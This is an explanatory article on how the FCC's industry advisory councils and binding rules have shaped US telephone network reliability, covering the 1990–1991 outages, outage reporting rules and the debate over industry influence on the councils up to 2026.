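# Voluntary best practices and binding rules in US telecom reliability

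## How American telephone networks are run and regulated

In the United States, private companies own and run most of the telephone network, and keeping it working is mostly their job. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, has influenced how they do that job mainly through advice. Since 1991 it has convened councils of industry experts, which have published numbered recommendations, or best practices, for preventing network failures and attacks or limiting their effects. A carrier, meaning a company that provides telephone, mobile or similar service to the public, is free to ignore them. On some subjects the FCC has also imposed mandates, which are legal duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. Carriers, regulators and emergency services have disagreed for more than thirty years about where advice is enough.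 The disagreement concerns how a telephone network works and who is responsible when it fails.

### Switches, lines and signals

A cable called the loop connects an ordinary landline telephone to a nearby telephone exchange, which American engineers call a central office. A machine there, called a switch, joins one line to another for the length of a call. If the other party lives nearby, that switch may be able to complete the call alone. Otherwise the call leaves over a trunk, a transmission line between switches, and may pass through a tandem switch, which connects other switches, or through a long-distance company's switch. These definitions come from *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

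Signaling gives each switch its instructions. Noll (1992), in *Network Security and Reliability*, defines it as the control of the network to create, maintain and dismantle the paths that calls take. In older networks, the dialed number traveled from office to office over the same voice channel that would later carry the conversation, and a busy tone came back the same way. This tied up expensive circuits before anyone had spoken and let people avoid paying for calls by imitating the control signals.

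Newer networks send these instructions over a separate data network. The caller's central office sends a short message to the central office at the far end, which can reply that the line is busy without using a voice circuit. The main protocol for these messages is Signaling System 7, or SS7. The change made calls connect faster and made services such as caller ID possible. Mobile carriers also use signaling to locate their subscribers.

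The separate signaling network is small, however. In 1992, AT&T's long-distance network had more than 100 large switches but only 22 signal transfer points, the computers that route signaling messages. AT&T ran these in pairs, each at no more than half its capacity, so that either could do the work of both. The National Research Council warned in *Technology*, a chapter in a 1989 study of the public telephone networks, that losing both points in a pair would disrupt a carrier's service across a whole region.

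### Why single failures came to affect more people

During the 1980s carriers moved their traffic onto fewer, larger machines. Large local companies used computers to switch calls in 26 percent of their switching offices in 1980, and GAO reported a projection that this share would reach 94 percent by 1994. Local carriers had 0.5 million miles of optical fiber in 1986 and more than 3 million by the end of 1990. According to Noll, a single strand routinely carried over 30,000 telephone circuits. Each change saved money because carriers needed fewer routes and buildings, and so paid for less land and labor.

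It also meant that a single failure could cut off more callers. In November 1988 an accidental cut through one fiber cable in New Jersey removed capacity for 200,000 conversations an hour. Six months earlier, a fire in a central office at Hinsdale, Illinois, had disrupted service for tens of thousands of households and businesses, some of them for weeks. The National Research Council accepted that fires will happen, but attributed the extent of this one's effects to how much traffic the carriers had concentrated in one building.

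Software added a risk that duplicate hardware doesn't remove. Carriers install key processors in pairs so that a switch can keep working if one breaks. But both processors usually run the same program, so a single programming error can make both fail. An error in one machine can also spread to others through the signaling network.

In some respects, the new networks were at least as good as the old ones. AT&T had three physically separate routes across the country and an automatic system that began to restore circuits less than a minute after a failure. These mostly protected long-distance traffic. At the local end, Noll notes, a customer usually had one loop and one central office, with no spare for either.

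### The breakup of the Bell System

Until 1984, AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, dominated American telephony. There were also hundreds of independent telephone companies, but the national network ran on Bell technology and largely by Bell rules, as Wohlstetter recalls. On January 1, 1984, under a court-approved reorganization plan, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to seven new regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, in which it competed with MCI and Sprint. A coast-to-coast call could now cross the networks of three separate companies.

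The Bell System had in practice set the industry's technical standards, but after its breakup rivals had to negotiate them. In *Public Switched Networks in the Year 2000*, another chapter of the 1989 study, the National Research Council committee found that nobody any longer had full responsibility for designing and maintaining the network from end to end. The committee doubted that competing networks would serve as spares for one another, because some of them ran along the same strips of land, where one accident could cut them all, and incompatible equipment made it hard for one network to carry another's calls. It also thought that competition weakened the incentive to pay for spare capacity.

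Carriers could still cooperate voluntarily. In February 1992, about fifteen of them agreed to help one another restore service in New York City. If a company could not repair a serious failure within two hours, the others would lend it spare capacity and be reimbursed for their expenses. The city official who ran the scheme had no real power to force anyone to take part. Noll, who described the agreement, wondered whether such a fragmented network needed some central oversight and whether the FCC might provide it.

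### The FCC, its rules and its advisers

The FCC has up to five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and it acts by majority vote under powers Congress has given it by statute. According to GAO, it played "a very limited role" in the reliability of the telephone network before 1990. However, Kraushaar reports in *Quality-of-Service Measurement and the Federal Communications Commission* that the commissioners told their staff to watch for any decline in service quality as the breakup approached at the end of 1983. The FCC knew little about outages until 1992, when it began to require reports of them after a run of large failures in 1990 and 1991.

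To bind carriers, the FCC normally has to make a rule through notice and comment, a procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for federal agencies. The agency publishes a proposal and invites written comments from the public. It must consider the comments and explain its final decision, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency skipped a step, acted unreasonably or exceeded its powers.

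Comments on a proposed rule can change the final version. In March 2013 the FCC proposed rules for the companies that deliver emergency calls to 911 call centers, and received twenty-nine comments and nine replies. The proposal had suggested backup-power requirements for all central offices, but that December the final order, *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013), applied them only to offices that directly serve a 911 call center. Partly because of such cuts, the FCC's estimate of the total cost fell from $16.1–44.1 million to about $9 million a year.

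A rule that makes companies collect or file information also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In 2008, the office rejected an FCC rule on backup power, saying the FCC had failed to seek public comment (Ziegler, 2008). The rule, which wireless companies were also fighting in court, never took effect.

The councils have a much weaker legal position. They are federal advisory committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. An agency that sets one up must give it a charter, balance the points of view among its members, announce its meetings and in general open them to the public. A federal official must attend. The committee may study a problem and vote on recommendations, but it may not make rules, order companies to do anything or impose penalties, and the agency is free to disregard its recommendations. Working groups do much of the drafting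 and report to the full committee, and the open-meeting requirement generally does not apply to them. The FCC's first reliability council, the Network Reliability Council, dates from December 1991. To make a council's recommendation binding, the FCC has to go through rulemaking, like any other agency.

### From advice to mandate

There are several intermediate steps between pure advice and a fixed legal standard. The table illustrates them with backup power at a central office, which needs batteries or a generator to keep working when the electricity fails. The second example is hypothetical, and the others come from the FCC's 2013 order and the filings it cites.

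| Step | What the carrier must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published recommendation | Nothing | A council suggests running each generator for an hour a month and five hours once a year. |
| Public endorsement | Nothing; it chooses to voice support | A carrier says that it supports the council's practices on generators. |
| Private assurance | Nothing; it chooses to describe its own arrangements to the regulator | Verizon tells the FCC that almost all its central offices have generators with 72 hours of fuel. |
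| Duty to report failures | Notify the regulator after a large enough outage | A central office loses power, 30,000 users lose service for 30 minutes, and the carrier files a report. |
| Duty to certify | Sign a formal statement that stated practices are in place | An officer certifies each year that central offices serving 911 call centers have 24 hours of backup power, or explains what the carrier does instead. |
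| Duty to meet a standard | Comply or face enforcement | Iowa requires at least two hours of battery power in every central office. |

Each step has more legal force than the one before, but it does not necessarily set a higher standard. Iowa's binding minimum is two hours, while Verizon described 72 hours of fuel that no FCC rule then required. Assurances can describe excellent arrangements, but a carrier that later lets those arrangements lapse has broken no reliability rule. Many carriers also prefer to give assurances in confidence, so customers cannot check them, though Verizon gave its assurance in a public filing.

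Rules that require carriers to report failures give the regulator facts only after people have lost service, and they do not require anyone to fix the cause. In 2013 the FCC considered having carriers report periodically on how far they followed best practices. It rejected the idea partly because a carrier could admit to a weakness without fixing it. An earlier round of reports on 911 networks had also been too general to show whether any particular network was reliable.

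Under the 2013 rule, a corporate officer with authority over the network's budget must sign the certification under penalty of perjury, and the carrier must keep its supporting records for two years. The carrier must also take "reasonable measures" for reliability, and FCC staff can order repairs if its alternatives to the listed practices fall short. Without that duty or the staff's power to order repairs, a certification would be much closer to an assurance.

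### The case for each approach

Supporters of voluntary practice start from the point that the people who run a network usually know more about how it fails than a regulator does. A council can bring together engineers from rival companies, publish the practices they agree on, and revise them without a rulemaking. In the 2013 proceeding, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, an industry standards body, argued that mandates reflect the circumstances of one moment while best practices keep evolving. The 2013 rule's later history gives that argument some support. More than eleven years after the rule was adopted, the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2025) acknowledged that the agency had never updated it for the move to internet-based 911 systems. This was still only a proposal to revise the rule, and the Federal Register (2025) gave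 the public until July 21 to comment and until August 18 to reply. But industry consensus can also be slow. The National Research Council found that negotiations over technical standards sometimes lasted until the product was out of date.

Differences between networks are probably the stronger argument for flexibility. An association of small western carriers told the FCC that a mountain town likely to be snowed in for weeks needs different batteries and generators from a Great Plains town hit by a tornado every decade or so. An Alaskan carrier said it could not always follow every best practice in the bush. A uniform rule may therefore require too much in some places and too little in others. Local noise and fuel-storage laws can also forbid the generator that a federal rule would require.

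The case for mandates is that a carrier bears only part of the loss when its service fails. A carrier that buys a backup generator pays the full cost. If it does not buy one and the power goes out, it loses some revenue and goodwill, but a person who cannot call an ambulance loses far more. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore tend to spend too little on guarding against rare, severe failures, even if its engineers know how to do so. The National Research Council concluded in 1989 that carriers were unlikely to add spare capacity in the national interest without financial incentives, legislation or a way to recover the expense.

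The worry grew when the FCC moved large local carriers to price caps around 1991. Price caps limit what a company may charge and let it profit by cutting costs, so FCC staff feared that service would suffer. The limited early evidence did not support this fear. Kraushaar could trace only two measures back to 1985, customer satisfaction and the wait for a dial tone, and neither showed an obvious decline. Neither measure captures much about rare catastrophic failures, which matter most here.

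Carriers reply that competition already punishes unreliable companies. That may be true for a business that can see which carrier fails less often and switch to it. But the FCC thought it did not describe 911 service well, because most call centers have few providers to choose from and usually cannot find out how their provider protects its network.

Carriers and the FCC have also disagreed about cost. In 2013, carriers told the agency that they already followed most of the practices it wanted to require, but that a mandate would be expensive. The FCC answered that if they already followed the practices, the added cost should be small. That is a fair point about generators a carrier has already bought, but it does not address the carriers' other complaint, that they would have to document compliance and would lose the freedom to choose a different solution at a particular site.

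## The outages of 1990 and 1991 and the first reliability council

The FCC set up its first reliability council after a series of large telephone failures from January 1990 to September 1991. Faulty software caused the largest. A small programming error disabled a great deal of working equipment, and the companies involved had little idea at first what had gone wrong.

### AT&T's long-distance failure of January 1990

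In mid-December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into the signaling processors of all 114 of its long-distance switches. To make the switches react faster, the update changed how a switch returned to service after a short stop. Under the old software, the returning switch sent its neighbors a message that it was working again, and they checked. Under the new software, it resumed sending calls, and each neighbor marked it as back when the first call message arrived. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, explained the change and its consequences to the trade magazine *Telephony*, and Neumann (1990) circulated the explanation to other computer scientists in *Cause of AT&T network failure*.

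On the afternoon of Monday, January 15, 1990, the failure developed as follows:

1. Equipment connecting trunk lines to AT&T's New York switch developed a fault. The switch spent four to six seconds resetting the equipment and sent the other switches a message that it was accepting no new calls.
2. The New York switch returned to service and began sending calls. When the first call message reached a neighboring switch, the neighbor started updating its records to show New York as working.
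3. Another call message from New York arrived before the neighbor had finished. The new software could not handle the overlap. The neighbor detected a serious error in its signaling processor and shut itself down to avoid spreading the trouble.
4. The neighbor reset itself, came back and began sending calls of its own. Switches connected to it then received closely spaced messages and failed in the same way.

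The two messages had to arrive very close together, less than ten milliseconds apart according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on press and technical accounts. Burke traced the fault to a misplaced "break", an instruction that makes a program leave the block of code it is running. The processor therefore skipped the step that should have handled the second message and then overwrote data it still needed. Each switch had a backup processor, but another pair of closely spaced messages could disable that too. AT&T had tested the update, and it had run through the busy Christmas season without trouble.

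Shutting down at the first sign of an error is normally sensible because it isolates a faulty machine. But here every switch had the same fault, so every recovery set off more shutdowns. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, said the error appeared to be in a feature the company had added as a backup (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown*, 1990). Engineers broke the cycle by cutting the number of messages on the signaling network, which gave the switches time to finish resetting.

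The failure lasted about nine hours, from 2:25 p.m. until 11:30 p.m. AT&T gave figures in a notice to employees, which survives among mailing-list posts by Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990). Of 148 million call attempts that day, 83 million were completed and 65 million failed. On a typical business day, 25 to 30 million attempts failed anyway because the line was busy or the caller gave up. That leaves roughly 35 to 40 million extra failed attempts, with each redial counted separately. Burke's figure of more than 50 million blocked calls is possible, but it probably includes some that would have failed on any day.

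AT&T also told its employees that it could not compare the failure with a recent one at MCI, because competitors did not usually share such information. Eighteen months later, this lack of sharing was central to the FCC's account of another series of failures.

### The signaling failures of June and July 1991

In the summer of 1991, signaling failures cut off local service in several cities within about three weeks. The first came on June 10 in Los Angeles, where the local carrier was Pacific Bell. The University of Kansas' *Reliability*, a short list of outages whose counts tend to run high, put the number at 2 million homes. The Deseret News, in *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991), gave these figures for the rest:

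| Date | Area | Carrier | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Washington, D.C., Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | Bell Atlantic | 5 million | 8 hours |
| June 26 | Los Angeles | Pacific Bell | 3 million | 3 hours |
| July 1 | Pittsburgh | Bell Atlantic | 1 million | 6 hours |
| July 1 | San Francisco | Pacific Bell | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| July 2 | Pittsburgh | Bell Atlantic | The same 1 million | 3 hours |

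Press accounts disagree on some details. One Los Angeles Times article dated the second Los Angeles failure to July 26, almost certainly a mistake for June 26. The paper's report at the time, *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload*, covered both that failure and the Washington failure of the same day, which it said affected 6.7 million customers.

The common element was equipment from DSC Communications of Plano, Texas, which made signal transfer points, the devices that route signaling messages. In July its vice president Frank Perpiglia told a House subcommittee that a recent software change contained three wrong binary digits, according to a Washington Post article abridged for teaching in Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software*. A later report by DSC and Bell Communications Research described the error as a typing mistake, a "6" in place of a "D" in a line of 23 characters. The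 two accounts probably describe the same error, because in hexadecimal, a notation programmers often use for machine instructions, D stands for 1101 and 6 for 0110, which differ in three digits.

DSC had designed its machines to route messages around minor faults, such as the failure of a single circuit board. With the error in place, a machine that encountered such a fault instead sent out a flood of meaningless messages. These crowded out the ordinary messages that set up calls, and the signaling system shut down. Callers could not get through even if the telephones, lines and switches all worked.

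Callers then worsened the congestion by redialing. In Los Angeles, it began with an overload between offices in Sherman Oaks and downtown, and repeated attempts spread it across a network with about 3 million customers. The police department's 911 center took just over 400 calls in the first half hour. Some callers had dialed ordinary numbers and reached 911 by mistake, and others were only checking whether it worked. Several people with real emergencies had trouble getting through, including one reporting that a car had hit a child.

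DSC normally tested software for four months before releasing it. Perpiglia said that the company had skipped the full test because the change was so small. He also said that DSC had made the change at one customer's request and sent it to five of the seven regional telephone companies between December 1990 and April 1991. The later joint report described a patch for a defect that DSC had found while field-testing an update in June. Perpiglia's dates fit more easily with a first failure on June 10, but the joint report followed a longer investigation, and the published accounts do not establish which version is correct.

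Finding the error took days even with 200 people searching at DSC's headquarters. On July 4 they narrowed the search to 200 lines of software, which they read by eye, and on July 5 they confirmed that DSC was at fault. The company promised changes that would act "like a fuse on a power line", TIME reported, and keep small faults from growing into large ones.

### What the FCC concluded

The FCC sent Congress its findings that July. Its investigators wrote that key operations staff at Bell Atlantic seemed not to have known about Pacific Bell's failure on June 10, sixteen days before their own. None of the local companies had officially told the others about its problems, and American carriers also did not know about similar failures abroad. The investigators believed that sharing this information could have prevented or at least limited the later outages, as the Los Angeles Times reported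 in *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*.

Limiting the outages seems a more realistic hope than preventing them. DSC did not find its error until July 5, so Pacific Bell could not have told anyone on June 10 how to fix it. A warning could still have helped, because Bell Atlantic's trouble began in Baltimore during a routine equipment modification, which the company might have postponed or watched more closely.

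The investigators also found "virtually no evidence" that the telephone system as a whole had become less reliable. FCC Chairman Alfred Sikes said the failures were probably inadvertent side effects of progress. On July 31 the FCC (1991) published figures showing that the regional companies' service quality had generally improved or held steady, but those figures stopped at the end of 1990, before the failures. The FCC had little evidence of a decline partly because it did not yet collect regular reports of outages and so knew little about large ones.

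### The New York power failure

In January 1991, accidental damage to a fiber cable cut off long-distance calls around New York and halted trading at the New York Mercantile Exchange, the world's largest energy futures market. AT&T's third major failure in two years, which was unrelated to software, came on September 17, when a switching office in Lower Manhattan ran out of power.

Warm weather was straining the city's electricity supply that day, so at 10 a.m. AT&T moved the office onto its own power. The diesel generators did not take over because a rectifier, which converts alternating current to direct current, had malfunctioned. The office ran instead on a battery with about six hours of reserve. Alarms sounded, but the operators missed them and discovered the problem only at 4:30 p.m., when they tried to return to the public supply. The battery died before they could make repairs. AT&T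 officials gave this account in the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on telephone lines to carry voice and data for air traffic control, so it lost radar sites, radio channels and computer links in the outage. GAO reported that 1,174 flights were late or canceled, that 85,000 passengers were affected, and that full service took more than seven hours to return. Sikes was among the stranded passengers.

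AT&T wrote to Sikes that its staff had not followed existing procedures and that the cause was not an inherent flaw in its systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*. This failure was harder to prevent through advice than the ones in June, because AT&T already had the right instructions, whereas Bell Atlantic had lacked information that another company possessed.

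### GAO's count of outages

Nobody yet knew how common such failures were. Representative Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, asked GAO to find out. GAO sent a questionnaire to the 15 holding companies that controlled more than 93 percent of local lines and to the three main long-distance companies, which had nearly 89 percent of their market. The questionnaire covered every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. All the companies replied.

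They reported 1,006 outages affecting 69.3 million customers. Software caused 198 of the outages, which affected 37 million customers, while hardware caused 273, which affected 8 million. The software category included faulty fixes from suppliers as well as errors in the original design.

A single software failure in 1990 affected 21.7 million customers. GAO did not name it, but it was probably AT&T's January outage. Even without it, software would still rank first among causes, with 15.3 million customers affected. The companies reported even fewer failures in signaling equipment, but those 14 failures affected 9.6 million customers. The ten largest outages accounted for more than half of the customers affected. A carrier could therefore have fewer outages every year and still cut off service to more customers, if the remaining outages were large enough.

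GAO's figures do not show whether the FCC was right that reliability had held up. The number of outages rose from 487 in 1990 to 519 in 1991, while the number of customers affected fell from 36.8 million to 32.5 million. Excluding the 21.7 million customers affected by a single event in 1990, that number more than doubled. Two years are too few to show a trend, particularly when one event can determine whether the number rises or falls.

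GAO did not corroborate everything the companies reported, though it did check that their answers included the major outages already known to the FCC. The customer count is also partly an estimate. For failures at a central office or on a local line, GAO counted the lines affected. Elsewhere in the network it counted voice circuits, each of which serves many people at different times. The total is best read as a rough measure of lost service.

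### A council and a duty to report

The FCC had started to respond before the New York failure. In July 1991 the commissioners decided in a closed session to do more research on reliability, create a special staff for it and require carriers to report outages. Some members of Congress wanted the FCC to do more. The House Committee on Government Operations examined the agency's performance and asked in the title of its report, *Asleep at the Switch?* (1991), whether the FCC had neglected the public telephone network.

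Columbia University economist Eli Noam, one of the committee's witnesses, argued in *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight* (1991) that collecting information and convening meetings were welcome, but that carriers also needed a financial reason to improve. Since no company is responsible for a call's whole path, each can save money by letting its own part decline to the level of the weakest part. Customers cannot easily judge reliability before they buy, which tempts companies to compete on price and spend less on quality.

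Noam proposed combining several measures of reliability into one index, weighted by what users said mattered most to them. The FCC would then build the index into carriers' price caps, so that reliable carriers earned more and unreliable ones less. Each company could decide how to raise its score. Noam was less keen on fixed federal standards. Many of the larger states already set minimums, such as how quickly a caller should hear a dial tone, and Noam knew of none that was unacceptably low. Noam thought a federal standard would be justified if there were evidence that state standards were weak or inconsistent.

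Markey favored legislation. His subcommittee's hearings in 1991 and 1992 covered H.R. 4789, a bill that would require the FCC to set and enforce reliability standards (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Telephone network reliability*, 1992).

The FCC instead created the Network Reliability Council in December 1991. It had more than 30 members, including the chief executives of most major telephone companies, along with equipment makers, consumers, large users and state regulators.

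The FCC's diagnosis largely explains this choice. It had found no general decline for a minimum standard to correct, but it had found companies failing to warn one another about faults in similar equipment. It also saw limits to its powers. James Spurlock, an official in the division that regulated telephone carriers, said after the New York failure that any further duty to cooperate would have to come from Congress. The FCC could convene a council without a new law. The rank of the members probably mattered too, since a chief executive could tell engineers to share details with a rival and could pay for the changes they recommended. As a utility commissioner in New York State, Noam had seen carriers willingly discuss reliability together "once prodded".

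A council was a good way to address the ignorance at Bell Atlantic, but a weaker way to address DSC's decision to skip a test it knew how to run, or the alarm that operators in Manhattan missed. The council could remind companies of such things, but its advice would not make neglecting them more expensive. Noam's index would have made neglect more expensive for the carriers, without requiring the FCC to know anything about rectifiers or computer code.

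The reporting rule was binding, but it governed only disclosure. The FCC proposed it in *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Notification* (1991), which appeared in the Federal Register eight days after the New York failure. Officials had said carriers would have to notify one another as well as the FCC, but GAO described the rule adopted on February 13, 1992, as a requirement to notify the FCC. Carriers had to give notice within 90 minutes if an outage affected at least 50,000 customers and lasted 30 minutes or more, and they had to send a full written report within 30 days. The rule took effect on April 6, according to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team, an industry working group, and the FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers.

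GAO calculated that the original reporting threshold would have covered only 121 of the 1,006 outages in its survey, but that those outages accounted for 47.6 million of the 69.3 million customers affected. By the end of September 1992, carriers had reported 54 outages to the FCC, affecting nearly 10 million customers. GAO's survey had found 43 of that size in the same months of 1991 and 24 in 1990. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because the companies had compiled the earlier figures after the fact.

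## Who sat on the councils, 1992 to 2026

On January 6, 1992, the FCC chartered the Network Reliability Council (NRC) for two years. It then renewed the council, widened its work and renamed it twice, and by 2026 it had chartered seventeen councils in all. People from the communications industry have generally held most of the seats, but by 2026 they came from a much wider range of companies than in the 1990s.

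### From outages to cybersecurity

| Council | Term began | Prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, first term | January 1992 | Preventing telephone outages |
| NRC, second term | January 1994 | New technologies; 911 service during outages |
| Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC), counted as the third | 1996 | Making competing networks work together |
| NRIC, counted as the fourth | January 1998 | The year 2000 date problem |
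| NRIC V | 2000 | Internet-style networks; high-speed data over telephone lines |
| NRIC VI | January 2002 | Homeland security |
| NRIC VII | 2004 | Wireless and public data networks |
| Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC) I and II | About 2007; March 2009 | Media and public safety systems as well as telephone networks |
| CSRIC III | March 2011 | Cybersecurity |
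| CSRIC IV to IX | 2013 to 2024 | Emergency alerts, signaling security, 5G mobile networks |
| CSRIC X | March 2026 | Submarine cables, ransomware, 911 access |

The numbering includes the NRC's two terms, so NRIC VI was the fourth council called NRIC. The date for CSRIC I is an estimate based on the two-year length of charters and a letter to members of Congress in which FCC Chairman Ajit Pai dated CSRIC II to March 2009 (FCC, 2020).

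The FCC (1994) asked the NRC, in its second term, to encourage companies to follow the council's own first recommendations, to assess how well these worked, and to find out whether outages affected some places or groups of people more than others.

The council added "Interoperability" to its name after the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The term refers to the ability of different companies' networks and equipment to work together. Section 256 of the Act required the FCC to oversee how carriers planned connections between their networks, and the FCC passed the task to the council in April 1996. Quello (1997), in *Press Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, welcomed the council's apparent conclusion that the FCC should look to industry before government for technical standards.

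The next council prepared for the year 2000. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The director of the FCC's Year 2000 task force served as the council's federal officer. Less than a year before the deadline, Gregson (1999) reported in *NRIC Wants More Wireless Participation* that the council was appealing for more help from wireless companies.

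After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FCC Chairman Michael Powell chartered NRIC VI to prepare the networks for terrorism. NRIC (2003) reported that by March 2003 the council had brought in senior executives from cable, satellite and internet companies and proposed 151 cybersecurity practices. *Industry Influence on an FCC Advisory Panel*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says cybersecurity officially became part of the council's mission in March 2011, although the councils had been writing advice on it for years by then.

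### How a council works

The FCC invites nominations from the public. Its chairman appoints each council's members and presiding officer and decides what the council studies. A federal official, who must attend each meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the meeting.

The full council has to meet only about twice a year. Between meetings, its working groups, which NRIC often called focus groups, draft reports by telephone, video and email, and the full council then votes on them. The groups can include people who are not on the council. At NRIC VI's last meeting, in December 2003, members voted on the final recommendations of the reliability, interoperability and broadband groups.

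Accounts differ on how closely members read what they vote on. Several people familiar with CSRIC told POGO that it often acted as a rubber stamp for its working groups. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2004) reports that about 68 percent of the advisory committee members who answered its survey said their committees deliberated on working groups' proposals to at least a moderate extent. But GAO surveyed all seven of the FCC's advisory committees, and the members were judging their own diligence.

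The councils cost the FCC little because their members work without government pay. In the charter it published in *Network Reliability and Interoperability Council to Hold Meeting* (2002), the FCC estimated its own annual cost at $200,000 and its labor at three staff-years, and it expected companies and other government bodies to supply another twelve staff-years.

### Counting the members

The FCC has described its councils as balanced. In 2013, for example, it called the members of CSRIC IV a "diverse and balanced mix" of viewpoints. The membership lists allow a rough check of that claim.

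GAO gave the first council's size and the kinds of people on it, but not the number of each. The FCC's *Commission Meeting To Hear Recommendations of the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council* (1997) lists 41 member organizations by type. In May 2026, the FCC (2026) named 54 members and two co-chairs to CSRIC X.

In the table below, each seat counts once, under the organization it represents. A Meta engineer who represents the submarine cable owners' association counts under trade associations. The 1997 column merges the FCC's categories, so carriers include cable, satellite and internet access companies. The FCC did not sort the 2026 list into categories, and a few placements are debatable. For example, Aira Tech Corp counts as a technology company, although its representative is its chief of blind initiatives.

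| Type of member | NRIC, July 1997 | CSRIC X, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 16 | 7 |
| Equipment makers and other technology companies | 4 | 18 |
| Trade associations and industry research or standards bodies | 13 | 12 |
| Large business users | 3 | 1 |
| Public safety bodies | 0 | 6 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 6 |
| State utility regulators | 1 | 1 |
| Residential consumer and disability groups | 2 | 3 |
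| Universities | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 56 |

Carriers' share of the seats fell from 39 percent to 13 percent, while technology companies, public safety bodies and federal agencies gained. The 2026 list includes no tribal organization, although Pai had told Congress that tribal interests had been represented continuously since 1992.

POGO counts members as private sector if they work for a for-profit company or belong to an industry trade association. By this definition, the private sector held 36 of the 41 seats in 1997 (88 percent) and 38 of the 56 in 2026 (68 percent). For the years between, POGO pooled four consecutive councils, starting with CSRIC III in 2011, and counted 124 of their 183 members as private sector, also 68 percent. The private sector's share therefore fell sometime after 1997 and has barely changed since.

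Working groups have leaned further toward industry. POGO found that industry representatives chaired or co-chaired more than 80 percent of the groups on those four councils. Radio World reported that the heads Pai named for CSRIC VI's three groups came from the companies West Safety Services, Qualcomm and Oracle. On CSRIC X, ten of the twelve co-chairs come from industry, and every group has at least one industry co-chair.

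### The charge of industry dominance

POGO argues that this membership has steered the councils toward inaction. Its best evidence is the makeup of a CSRIC V group that studied weaknesses in SS7, the older signaling protocol. Fifteen of the group's twenty members came from the private sector and five from government, with no academics or consumer advocates. Both co-chairs worked for companies, and the lead editor, John Marinho, worked for CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association.

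POGO's *How Industry Influence at the FCC Risks Our Digital Security* draws on the group's emails. In one, an FCC official complained that the draft left out changes from experts at the Department of Homeland Security. Marinho replied that they had arrived too late and would go into a later version. Senator Ron Wyden wrote in 2018 that department officials said the group had rejected the vast majority of their edits to the final report. This is stronger evidence than a head count because it concerns what happened to the text. But it covers only one group, and much of the account comes from officials who did not get the changes they wanted.

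POGO also suggests that the councils may have broken the balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Membership counts alone are probably not enough to prove a violation, because the regulations set no quotas. They call for a cross-section of people who are affected, interested and qualified, and for relevant expertise on technical committees. GAO concluded in 2004, years before the councils POGO examined, that the FCC generally followed the Act.

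GAO found a problem with members' roles. The FCC had appointed all of them as representatives of organizations, so they did not undergo the conflict-of-interest reviews that apply to independent experts. Yet 22 percent of survey respondents did not describe their advice as that of a representative, and most of these said they gave their own expert opinion.

Defenders of the councils say the industry has knowledge the FCC lacks. One committee chairman told GAO that the agency did not have enough technical expertise, and another said it could not afford to hire people of the same caliber. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, told POGO that he and his staff had asked the industry whom to appoint, and defended this as necessary to get companies to take part.

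Pai added that companies rarely share a single position. That is plausible, since an equipment maker may profit from a security requirement that a carrier has to pay for. The move from carriers to technology companies may therefore have changed the councils more than the steady 68 percent suggests. Still, the need for operators' knowledge explains why they should be members, but not why industry should lead nearly every working group.

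The FCC chose the questions, which is a better defense of the industry, though not of the FCC. Pai listed thirteen tasks that the agency had given CSRIC VI and VII, and in nine of them it had asked for best practices, so it is not surprising that the councils answered with voluntary measures. Their advice has still sometimes led to rules. CSRIC IV studied how precisely carriers could target emergency alerts to a threatened area. The FCC sought comment on that work before adopting a requirement in 2016, which it tightened in 2018.

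Only 54 percent of the FCC advisory committee members who answered GAO's survey were satisfied with how far the agency took their committees' advice into account. That is some evidence against industry control, although companies that want to avoid new rules lose little when the FCC ignores their suggestions.

When Acting Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel appointed CSRIC VIII in 2021, she acknowledged complaints that private companies had an "outsized voice" and promised to correct this, Radio World reported. The restructured council had a co-chair from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. POGO had wanted seats split equally among industry, academia, independent civil society groups and government. On a council the size of CSRIC X, an equal split would give industry 14 seats instead of 38.

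### CSRIC X and the bill to make the council permanent

CSRIC X's charter runs from March 26, 2026, to March 25, 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026). FCC Chairman Brendan Carr chose Akhil Gokul of the equipment maker Ericsson and Sean Newell of the Justice Department's National Security Division as co-chairs. Many earlier chairs came from carriers, including the chief executives of NYNEX, Qwest and Nextel.

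Carr gave the council six tasks, each with its own working group:

| Subject | Co-chairs' organizations |
|---|---|
| National security and the market for dark fiber, which is optical fiber that is installed but not in use | Southern Company; Lumen |
| Security and resilience of submarine cables | Amazon Web Services; Ciena |
| SIM farms, banks of SIM cards that can send calls or texts in bulk | Palindrome Technologies; CTIA |
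| Common causes of "sunny day" outages, which happen without a storm or other disaster | Nebraska Public Service Commission; Rural Wireless Association |
| Multimedia and accessibility in 911 service | NENA, a 911 association; T-Mobile |
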